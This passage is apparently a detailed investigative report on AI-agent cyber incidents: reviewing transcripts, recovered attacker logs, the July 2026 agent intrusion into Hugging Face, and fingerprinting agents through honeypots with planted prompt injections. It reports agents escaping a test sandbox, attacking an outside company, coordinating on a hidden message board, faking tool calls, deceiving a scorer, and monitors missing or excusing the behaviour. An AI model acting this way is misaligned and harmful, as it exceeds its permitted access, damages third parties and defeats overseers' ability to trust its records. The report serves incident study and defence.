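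Where a reviewer looks within a transcript also matters. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions and turned to the real company only in the last 260 or so. A reviewer who read only the first half would have seen nothing wrong. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading just the start and end of some transcripts so that reviewers can cover more transcripts, which would probably have revealed the problem here.

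The July review was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which the model had broken its own target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. A search for failed attempts to end a task might have flagged it.

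Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging but a weak test of the scan. If detections are independent, a method that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it ran the wider scan, so a different kind of violation could be harder to find.

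### Human reviewers, fixed searches and language models

Human reviewers can weigh context and question an agent's explanation, but they are slow, and each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Reviewers also disagree, so the three experts who reviewed Happe and Cito's runs discussed their judgements to reach a consensus. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that can shorten the reading by turning a long transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the source passages. Reviewers can then check a doubtful entry without reading the whole transcript, but they can still easily overlook an action missing from the account.

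Fixed searches look for set words or patterns. They take few resources, give the same result each time, and work well for things with a definite form, such as an address outside the permitted range or a "command not found" error. They are less reliable for finding a meaning that can be worded in many ways. Dubois and colleagues searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. The search found a few, but manual review showed that models phrased refusals in many other ways, especially across model generations.

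Language models can recognise the same behaviour when it is worded differently. CAISI got better results when it gave its reviewer models the intended solution, the task's outcome, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could remove false alarms later but couldn't recover a case that nobody had flagged. It also combined the judgements of several models, and where they disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

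An agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer model. Anthropic tested monitors that read the agents' reasoning after a run, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. The Mythos 5 agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

In a separate test, Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each tool output from that run without the earlier context, and the model judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. A reviewer model might therefore do better if it judged the outputs before reading the agent's explanations. Nobody has shown that this works, and a model that also mistook simulated systems for real ones would raise many false alarms.

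Measured error rates are scarce, and CAISI gives none for its tool. Anthropic's result for its monitors covers only a handful of known incidents, and its classifiers for blocking dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. These results don't measure how often a reviewer misses violations in an ordinary set of runs, and they don't provide enough evidence to rank people, fixed searches and language models by accuracy.

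Evaluators could estimate how many violations the automated review missed by having people read a random sample of the runs it cleared. If they read 300 and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the cleared runs contained one, assuming the readers missed nothing. One percent would be about one run in a test with 122 runs, but about 1,400 in a set the size of Anthropic's July review.

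## Logs and reports from real intrusions

UK AISI and Anthropic could search the transcripts of their tests because they had run the agents themselves. The victim of a real intrusion usually has only the logs of its own systems, while the prompts and tool calls are on the attacker's computer or with the company that hosts the model. In several cases in 2025 and 2026, investigators also obtained records from the agent's side, and what they could learn about the tools depended largely on how they got those records.

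### Session logs that attackers left behind

One attacker broke into a server and copied two coding agents onto it, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

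The agents ran on that server, so their full logs were stored there too. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, OALABS reports that the logs contain the attacker's prompts, the tools used, the models' internal reasoning and any policy violations.

The attacker often typed only a vague instruction, such as "recon this", and left the details to Claude. This makes the logs better evidence of an agent's own tool choices than if he had specified each command. According to HEAL Security, he supplied address ranges, domain names and queries for Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and Claude identified the services with curl and basic shell commands. Shodan's operators scan the internet themselves, so an attacker who starts from their results may need to run few port scans. The GOAD agent had no such source and scanned the network in every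 run.

Some claims in the logs need outside confirmation. For each successful target, Claude wrote a report that explained how it had gained access and estimated what the stolen data was worth. Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money.

Claude flagged nine policy violations across the sessions and Codex flagged one, mostly when the attacker asked how to profit from the data. These ten blocks in 1,000 sessions are not a 1% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and not all requests concerned hacking. In one session, the attacker asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name and location.

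Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, got its evidence because an agent made a mistake. Hyrax (2026) describes an attacker, whom Unit 42 believes to be based in Zhuhai, China, running a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness with terminal access. In response to a command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of an isolated folder, which let outsiders read his exploit scripts, target lists, shell history and full session logs. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, he tried to exploit more than 400 targets.

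A shell history and a session log can both be accurate and still differ. Bash normally saves history only for interactive shells, so it may omit commands that a harness ran in the background. The session log also has gaps, because it omits anything the attacker typed directly into a terminal. An investigator with both records can start to separate the agent's choices from the attacker's.

This separation is harder in a case that Microsoft and Unit 42 researchers described for The DFIR Report, a security intelligence service. According to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, an exposed server showed that an operation called Bissa scanner had successfully exploited more than 900 targets with help from Claude Code. Claude Code was one part of the operation, so these break-ins can't all be attributed to an agent.

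Unit 42 also investigated a ransomware attack that used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques (*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*). During negotiations, the attacker told the investigators that the attack had used frontier models and agent frameworks. Someone demanding a ransom has a reason to exaggerate, so this claim needs support from the logs. The number of techniques also doesn't show how many programs the attacker used, since one program can carry out several techniques, as netexec did on GOAD.

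### What a model provider can report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in the use of its own product, Claude Code. It later attributed the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attempts succeeded in a small number of cases.

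In its full report of November 2025, Anthropic describes a toolkit of mostly open-source penetration-testing programs, such as network scanners, database exploitation tools and password crackers, with little custom malware. Most of these types of tools also appeared in the GOAD runs. Anthropic describes the types but doesn't count the calls to each, so its report can't be used to rank them by how often they were used.

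Even the tool families can be hard to count, as an earlier campaign shows. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described an extortionist whose Claude Code agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, which staff use to connect to a company's network from outside. The agent also created its own scanning frameworks, which an analyst could count as either network scanners or interpreter use.

A model provider can connect attacks on thirty organisations, each of which might have seen only the attack on itself. But Anthropic's logs would not contain sessions with other companies' models, such as the DeepSeek sessions in the Unit 42 case. Readers also depend on the provider's summary unless it shares the underlying records.

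### Symantec's list of 74 tools

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured an agent's full instructions but did not see the agent carry them out. They had set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks on it, to look like an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent searches for such services so that it can use other people's models without paying. The researchers published their report on 21 October.

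The instructions included about 74 tools, with functions ranging from internet-wide reconnaissance and attacks on common web frameworks to stealing databases and managing botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The agent's design allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

The honeypot did not execute any of the tools, so the list shows which tools the operators offered the model, not which ones it chose. An agent may never call a tool that suits its task, as in Peng and colleagues' web tests. If one of the tools is a general shell, the model might also have been able to run programs that are not on the list.

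The number happens to be close to the 72 command-line tools from the GOAD runs, but the agent actually called those tools. Defenders can use Symantec's list to learn what the operators prepared for, including credential theft and running botnets, but the list gives no reason to expect any particular tool in the next intrusion.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the July 2026 intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face has an unusually full public record because the victim, the company running the agents and an outside team all published accounts. The company running the agents, OpenAI, was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit specified software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment through a shared internal server meant to supply them with software packages.

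Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Elastic, a security software company, was later able to match the stages of the intrusion to existing detection rules.

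Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events but didn't know which model was behind them. On 27 July it released a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed.

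The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, according to the passage skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Besides its own records, Hugging Face had logs the agents had left on an outside code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. These logs showed the attackers' preparations before they reached its systems, which victims can rarely see.

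The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

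Not all of the 17,613 actions took place inside Hugging Face. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, so the 4,914 actions of the first two days (28% of the total) came before the break-in. Hugging Face later corrected its own wording on this point. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

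About two-thirds of the actions fell on 11 and 12 July, a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend slowed the company's response, although it didn't mention a delay when it disclosed the intrusion.

Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, noted that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud provider's interface as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. In a log that omitted the calls' arguments, they would look like an attempt to destroy systems.

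SANS, a security training organisation, says the logs also mixed events with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). An analyst could mistake this test code for real malware. SANS recommends rebuilding machines from known-good copies instead of relying on a reconstructed attack path that may be wrong. Investigators still need the reconstruction to learn what data the attackers took.

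### How OpenAI connected the two investigations

OpenAI noticed the problem on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off access, when its own monitoring tool flagged unusual calls that manage identities and permissions. Staff traced the calls to an ExploitGym run but at first saw no connection to the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier.

Matching data linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's far more firmly than a similar set of tools could have. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

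Unlike the victim, OpenAI could also attribute actions to models. An internal research model drove most of the intrusion, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One of these agents repeated an earlier break-in on a different Hugging Face machine and read information about that machine, but the system denied its attempts to get wider access.

The test results help explain the agents' behaviour. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had set up on the package server. Hugging Face had no access to the results, so it couldn't have found this pattern in its logs.

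In Hugging Face's timeline, the first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox came at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI gives 11:34 for its first confirmed administrator access to what appears to be the same service. The companies may have recovered different actions or used different standards for "confirmed". An auditor with only one of the records could be wrong by more than seven hours about when that stage began.

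The agents also left records on the open internet. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, based a companion report on more than 500 artifacts that the agents had placed in public repositories. OpenAI describes how agents controlled the compromised machines with a Python script that ran shell commands and uploaded the results to a public dataset, where other agents could read them. One of these agents read the results without contacting the compromised machines, so its part in the intrusion might not appear in those machines' logs.

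### What the agents' transcripts added

The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline had instead described one autonomous agent driven by several models.

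The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' likely motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agent was trying to cheat by reaching benchmark-related material that it believed the company might host. OpenAI also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

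Their evidence is that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the board, well before they attacked Hugging Face. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so the answers alone seemed useless to them. A search of Hugging Face's systems for benchmark files would fit either motive, so the victim's logs couldn't show which one the agents had. The models' written reasoning favours the second explanation, though it may not reveal everything that influenced their actions.

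Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, however, so the set contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

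False tool calls are a more serious problem for anyone counting tools. Just over 7% of the transcripts, or about 90, contained at least one, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may be referring to different copies of the record, but neither explains the difference. A process log kept outside the agent's control would show which command had run.

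| Source of the record | What it added | What it could not establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's logs and the sandbox logs | The path through the victim's systems and the exposed credentials | Which company's agents were involved, and why they acted |
| OpenAI's test and security records | The models responsible, the earlier incidents and the unsolved tasks | The full effect on Hugging Face |
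| Transcripts and message board read by Wijk and colleagues | The agents' reasoning, and how hundreds of them divided the work | Exact times, and events outside the period they studied |

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't investigate the earlier training incidents or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

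### Language models as investigators

Both Hugging Face and the METR team needed language models to read the records. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Running the model there also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, but its disclosure doesn't include an error rate for the model.

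The METR team reports more about the weaknesses of this approach. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off, and these produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private repository under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

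Sol had itself taken part in the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it would mislead them about other agents. They noticed no specific case of lying. Using a model from another developer would remove that conflict of interest, but it wouldn't remove ordinary errors. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but they say they had to rely substantially on the analysis agents because there was too much for people to read in the time available.

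OALABS faced a similar problem on a smaller scale and had Claude write ASF Triage, a program for searching the recovered sessions. The researchers could inspect and rerun such a program, but like any fixed search, it finds only what its rules cover.

### The signs that came before

Several warnings preceded the intrusion, and some reached people at OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. The same day, agents used exposed access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, but the activity did show that agents in a test could reach and change an outside service.

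The clearest early sign was an ordinary port sweep inside OpenAI's research network, which a monitoring tool reported on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

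The package server then failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found unauthorised accounts and an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents set up a new board the following day.

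OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. The port sweep supports the harsher reading. The alert worked and the responders correctly identified its source, but they treated the sweep as a side effect of a security test, in which scanning is normal. They had no rule requiring the run to end if scanning went beyond the assigned targets.

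The signs at Hugging Face were weaker. According to SANS, the reconnaissance appeared as separate probes, each below the threshold for escalation. OpenAI knew a test was running but underestimated its reach, while Hugging Face had no reason to connect a few small probes to another company's test.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and an alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

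### Why the totals cannot be compared

The cases come with impressive numbers, but almost every number counts something different:

| Case | Published figure | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| OALABS | More than 1,000 sessions | One stored conversation with an agent, of any length |
| Unit 42, exposed logs | More than 400 targets | One system or organisation the attacker tried to exploit |
| Symantec | About 74 tools | One function listed in the instructions |
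| Symantec | More than 127,000 requests | One message to the honeypot from any outside sender |
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | One recovered step, successful or not |
| Wijk and colleagues | More than 70,000 messages and files | One item on the message board, rebuilt from about 1.2 million entries |

The 127,000 requests Symantec reported came from tens of thousands of addresses between the honeypot's setup and the report's publication. They measure outside interest in the honeypot, not the activity of the agent with the 74 tools. That agent's design allows up to 100,000 actions, but nobody observed it reaching that limit.

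Even within one case, the number of requests can differ greatly from the number of actions. The control script on the compromised Hugging Face machines checked for new instructions every five seconds. One machine running for a full day would make 17,280 checks, almost as many as all the actions in Hugging Face's timeline. Most of those checks would involve no new decision by a model. The count of 1.2 million message-board entries is also misleading, because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries.

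Dividing one of these totals by another gives misleading rates. Dividing the 17,600 actions by the 700 attacking agents gives about 25 actions each, but the two counts come from different records. Hugging Face counted the actions it could recover over four and a half days, including actions before the break-in, while Wijk and colleagues counted the agents. Similarly, one breach may have taken many sessions, so 14 companies in 1,000 sessions doesn't mean a success rate of 1.4%.

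A fair comparison would need the executed commands from each case, sorted by the same rules. Symantec's list could not provide them, but the OALABS and Unit 42 session logs probably could, as could the Hugging Face transcripts once someone had accounted for the false tool calls.

### Which attackers investigators get to see

Investigators recovered these records because something went wrong for the attacker or the operator. The attacker in the OALABS case stored his logs on another person's server, and the Unit 42 attacker's agent published its own files. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, have collected many prompt logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. They say they have these logs because attackers make mistakes.

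Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers in the Talos material mostly used closed models. This may reflect the source of the logs, because the applications that left them are mainly used with closed models. An attacker who ran an open-weight model in a private harness would leave different files, and perhaps none that Talos was looking for.

Suppose that a share p of all intrusions by agents involves a certain tool. Investigators recover logs from a share a of the intrusions that use the tool, and from a share b of those that don't. The tool's share among the recovered cases is then:

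pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If half of all intrusions use nmap, and investigators recover logs from 20% of those but only 5% of the others, nmap will appear in 80% of the recovered cases. Collecting more cases from the same kind of source would not correct this overestimate. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real recovery rates. Careless attackers may well prefer standard tools while careful ones write their own, but the opposite is also possible.

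The Hugging Face case is biased in a different way, because the agents came from a company that could preserve their transcripts, wanted to explain the incident and gave outside researchers access. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automatic scorer. A criminal group would probably not share its transcripts and would have more reason to hide from people.

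In many intrusions, investigators will recover no agent logs. Zero Hunt describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The intruder went from a public data-analysis notebook to an internal database in under an hour. Sysdig concluded from the behaviour after the initial break-in that an agent was choosing the steps. It had no prompts or tool calls to confirm this, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that a skilled person or a prepared script would have behaved differently.

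## Identifying an agent from the commands and requests it leaves

Sysdig's analysts attributed the May 2026 intrusion to an agent based only on the attacker's behaviour at the target. Researchers have since measured how much such behaviour reveals about whether an attacker is an agent, a person or a fixed script, and about which model and harness an agent uses.

| Question | Evidence at the target | Common source of error |
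|---|---|---|
| Agent, person or script? | Whether the visitor reacts to the meaning of a text, and how quickly | A person may play along, and a slow agent may look like a person |
| Which model? | The wording of text it writes, the commands it chooses, the name it gives | The task also shapes the wording, and agents often give wrong names |
| Which harness? | How long it waits for a slow reply, whether its requests overlap | The model can set its own time limits, and short sessions contain few clues |

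An investigator has to establish that a session came from an AI agent before trying to identify the model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that browse websites, assumes that the site's operator has already established that a visitor is automated. A classifier built only to choose between models would also assign a model to a session that came from an ordinary script.

### Agent, person or script

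Reworr and Volkov (2024) made the first field attempt, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They put decoy servers at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of them sensitive-looking names, and listed them on Shodan and a similar search engine. The servers accepted SSH logins and recorded what visitors did. The login message, some command outputs and some files contained prompt injections, which are instructions placed in text in the hope that a language model reading it will follow them. These instructions asked the model to do a small extra task.

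A fixed script can't understand the request and carries on as before, while a person may comply but needs several seconds to read and type. In laboratory tests, agents running GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov therefore treated a visitor as a potential agent if it complied with the request, and as a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly. Speed alone would not have been enough, because most of the scripts that attacked the servers also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

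By January 2025, after about three months, the servers had recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. That is about one potential agent per million attempts. The proportion of attackers that were agents may differ, because a single attacker can make many attempts.

The eight cases are also uncertain. One visitor followed the text with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its own instructions in response to the server's request. Another followed the text but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov suspect the second visitor was a person who happened to comply, but say it could have been a slow agent.

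Newer agents make the speed test less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an agent running Kimi K3 against a decoy that required written notes. At one stage, the agent took between five and nine seconds to send each note, so a 1.7-second test would have missed it. Yet in one nine-second gap it produced 62 words, far more than a person can type in that time. The amount of new text per second may therefore separate agents from people better than the delay before a reply, although a person could paste in text written earlier.

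Models have also become better at recognising prompt injections. Pasquini and colleagues showed five models a published injection that asked for the name of the model. None of the 30 runs produced the right name. In the 21 runs where the researchers could fairly judge the agent's reaction, it recognised the injection every time, and in 12 of them it also called the machine a honeypot or a trap. The agents still sent some kind of answer 27 times, so the method can reveal that something is reading the text, but it may also alert the attacker to the decoy.

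Some attackers don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. A person may paste in commands that a chatbot wrote, and an agent may write a script and leave it running on its own. Reworr and Volkov designed their method only for autonomous agents, and their servers offered only SSH logins on the public internet, so the eight cases aren't evidence of how many agents attacked company websites in the same period.

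Websites can collect more evidence when a visitor uses a browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users who booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another, but the browser's technical details were of little help when several agents used the same browser. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, reports that she could distinguish every agent she tested from people when she combined network, web-request and browser evidence.

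These results have limited value against an agent that sends its requests with curl, because curl has no mouse pointer and doesn't run the code that a page uses to record scrolling. Monitors still have the network and request evidence, but the browsing studies did not test it on attacks.

There are also few real attacks to learn from. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, uses the same division into scripts, agents and people. It describes a "data desert" in which deployed honeypots collect mostly simple automated traffic, and the remaining evidence comes from small studies with human testers. Researchers who want to recognise agents therefore have to produce their own examples, and they choose the models, harnesses and tasks.

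### Model families from shell commands

Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) developed Trace, which identifies the model family behind an attacking agent from the shell commands the agent enters on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace assigned 98% of sessions to the right family among seven models. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the commands clearly differed between models in this test.

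The test used closed-set classification, in which the classifier learns from examples of each agent on a fixed list and then assigns every new session to one of them. *Known By Their Actions* contrasts this with open-set classification, where the classifier may also answer "unknown". The paper tests this ability by leaving one agent out of the training data and checking whether the classifier flags that agent's sessions as unknown or attributes them to an agent it knows.

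The difference matters as soon as attackers use models that are not on the list. If a share q of sessions comes from such models, a closed-set classifier gets all of those wrong. With 98% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy is:

0.98 × (1 − q)

If 30% of the sessions came from unlisted models, overall accuracy would fall to about 69%. Nobody knows the real share, and it rises whenever a developer releases a model that the classifier's owner has not yet added.

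Trace's test also included only one model from each family, so the classifier could have learned the habits of one version rather than those of the family. To find out, researchers would need to train it on one version and test it on another from the same developer.

All the sessions came from a single scenario similar to a capture-the-flag exercise, and the training and test sessions had the same distribution. Each model faced the same machine with the same goal, which makes small differences in habit easier to find. Another machine would have different files and services, which would call for different commands. The target and the tools strongly affected agents' choices in Peng and colleagues' web tests, and on another machine their effect could outweigh the differences between models. The 98% figure is good evidence that models have distinctive habits in shell commands, but it doesn't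 measure how well those habits would identify the model in an unfamiliar intrusion.

### Names and writing style

Pasquini and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions. They used 15 models, mainly in three general-purpose harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode). Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. In each run, they gave the agent one of seven tasks, worded in one of five ways. The tasks included finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and getting access without being noticed. Many of the most capable commercial models refused the attack tasks, so few of them are among the 15.

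The researchers built decoy services that offered bait, such as false credentials. Before releasing the bait, each decoy required the visitor to state which model it used, and two also required it to write short texts such as a log entry or a risk assessment. These requirements looked like a normal part of the service, and the answers gave the researchers two kinds of evidence, the declared model name and the writing style.

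Agents gave a name in 95% of the runs, and often gave more than one. Only about half of the names they sent matched the model in use. Many of the others were names of retired models, and some were placeholders. One agent running Grok 4.6 used 41 different names in 123 attempts to open a session, and gave its true name only once.

The first model name found in a run was correct in 76% of the runs. Skipping names that had an invalid form or were on a list of retired models and placeholders raised this to 89%. An investigator should therefore not assume that a model name in a request is correct, particularly if the model is old.

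To identify writing style, the researchers compared each new set of texts with a template for every model. They split words into overlapping sequences of two to five characters, so "logs" gives "lo", "og", "gs", "log", "ogs" and "logs". They gave more weight to sequences that were frequent in one text but rare in others. Each text then became a vector, a long list of numbers with one for each sequence.

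The average of these vectors over all the texts in a run is the run's fingerprint, f. A model's template, Tₘ, is the average fingerprint of a few known runs by model m. The researchers also subtract μ, the average over all the known runs, which removes much of what the models have in common, such as the vocabulary of the task. The program then picks the model m with the highest value of:

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

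The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a run at (3, 4) would have a cosine of 0.96 with a template at (4, 3) and 0.28 with one at (−3, 4), so the program would choose the model with the template at (4, 3). Because the cosine depends on direction, not length, strong and faint versions of a style can match the same template.

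Pasquini and colleagues call the method open-set because adding a model requires only a few runs to make its template, with no retraining. It isn't open-set in the stricter sense of *Known By Their Actions*, because it always picks the known model with the nearest template, however poor the match. A defender could have it answer "unknown" when the cosine similarity falls below a minimum, but would have to test where to set that minimum.

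### Tests on unseen tasks and harnesses

A classifier can appear to recognise models when it has partly learned to recognise their tasks. Each pairing of model and harness made six runs on a decoy, with tasks drawn at random, so one model could get several password tasks by chance. The classifier might then associate words about passwords with that model.

To check for this, the researchers built the templates from runs on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, then repeated this for every task. They also built templates from runs in two harnesses and tested them on runs in the third. The table shows how often the method identified the correct model out of 15 on the two decoys that collected text.

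| Decoy and evidence | Familiar tasks and harnesses | Unseen task | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server: declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Tool server: style | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Tool server: both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Change-request desk: declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change-request desk: style | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Change-request desk: both | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The combined method uses the declared name if it passes the rule, and style otherwise. Its accuracy of 90% to 92% therefore comes mostly from the names, and style adds just two or three points. The combined figures hardly change between columns because the rule for names isn't learned from tasks or harnesses.

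Under familiar conditions, identifying the model by style alone was correct in 45% of runs on the tool server and 54% on the change-request desk. Guessing among 15 models would be correct about 7% of the time, so style is informative, but relying on it would still be wrong about half the time. Style is more useful for narrowing the possibilities, since the right model was among the top three in 67% of runs on the tool server and 78% on the change-request desk. The figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the tool server's 45% runs from 35% to 55%.

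The drop from 45% to 36% on unseen tasks suggests that the classifier had learned something about the tasks on that decoy. The average did not change on the other decoy. The harness affected the wording less, with a loss of three or four points.

When agents had instructions to conceal their identity, the names they declared became unreliable, but their writing style remained informative.

Across the decoys, style alone identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. Closely related models may be especially hard to tell apart. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the working habits of ten coding agents and found that they were identifiable, but that distilled models, which learn from another model's output, behave much like that model. The name a model gives can also confuse it with a related one. On the SSH decoy, GLM-5.3-Flash tended to call itself GLM-5.3.

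### Which harness

Wording is little help in identifying the harness, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for traces of the harness's own code. Harnesses differ in how long they let a command run, whether they start several tool calls at once, and whether they hide strings that look like passwords before the model reads them. Each difference can affect what the target receives. For example, a connection that closes after a fixed time may reflect the harness's time limit.

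The researchers read the source code of about twenty harnesses and wrote rules based on their differences before running the tests. Each observation narrows the candidates to the harnesses that could have produced it. If a time limit fits harnesses A and B, and the pattern of overlapping requests fits B and C, only B fits both.

The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, the evidence met the strict rules, and these identifications were always right. Most of the others relied on weaker signs that the model could also have caused, such as several requests in one command or a custom time limit. Three of the six errors came from such cases, and the other three came from sessions of four to six requests, which left too little evidence.

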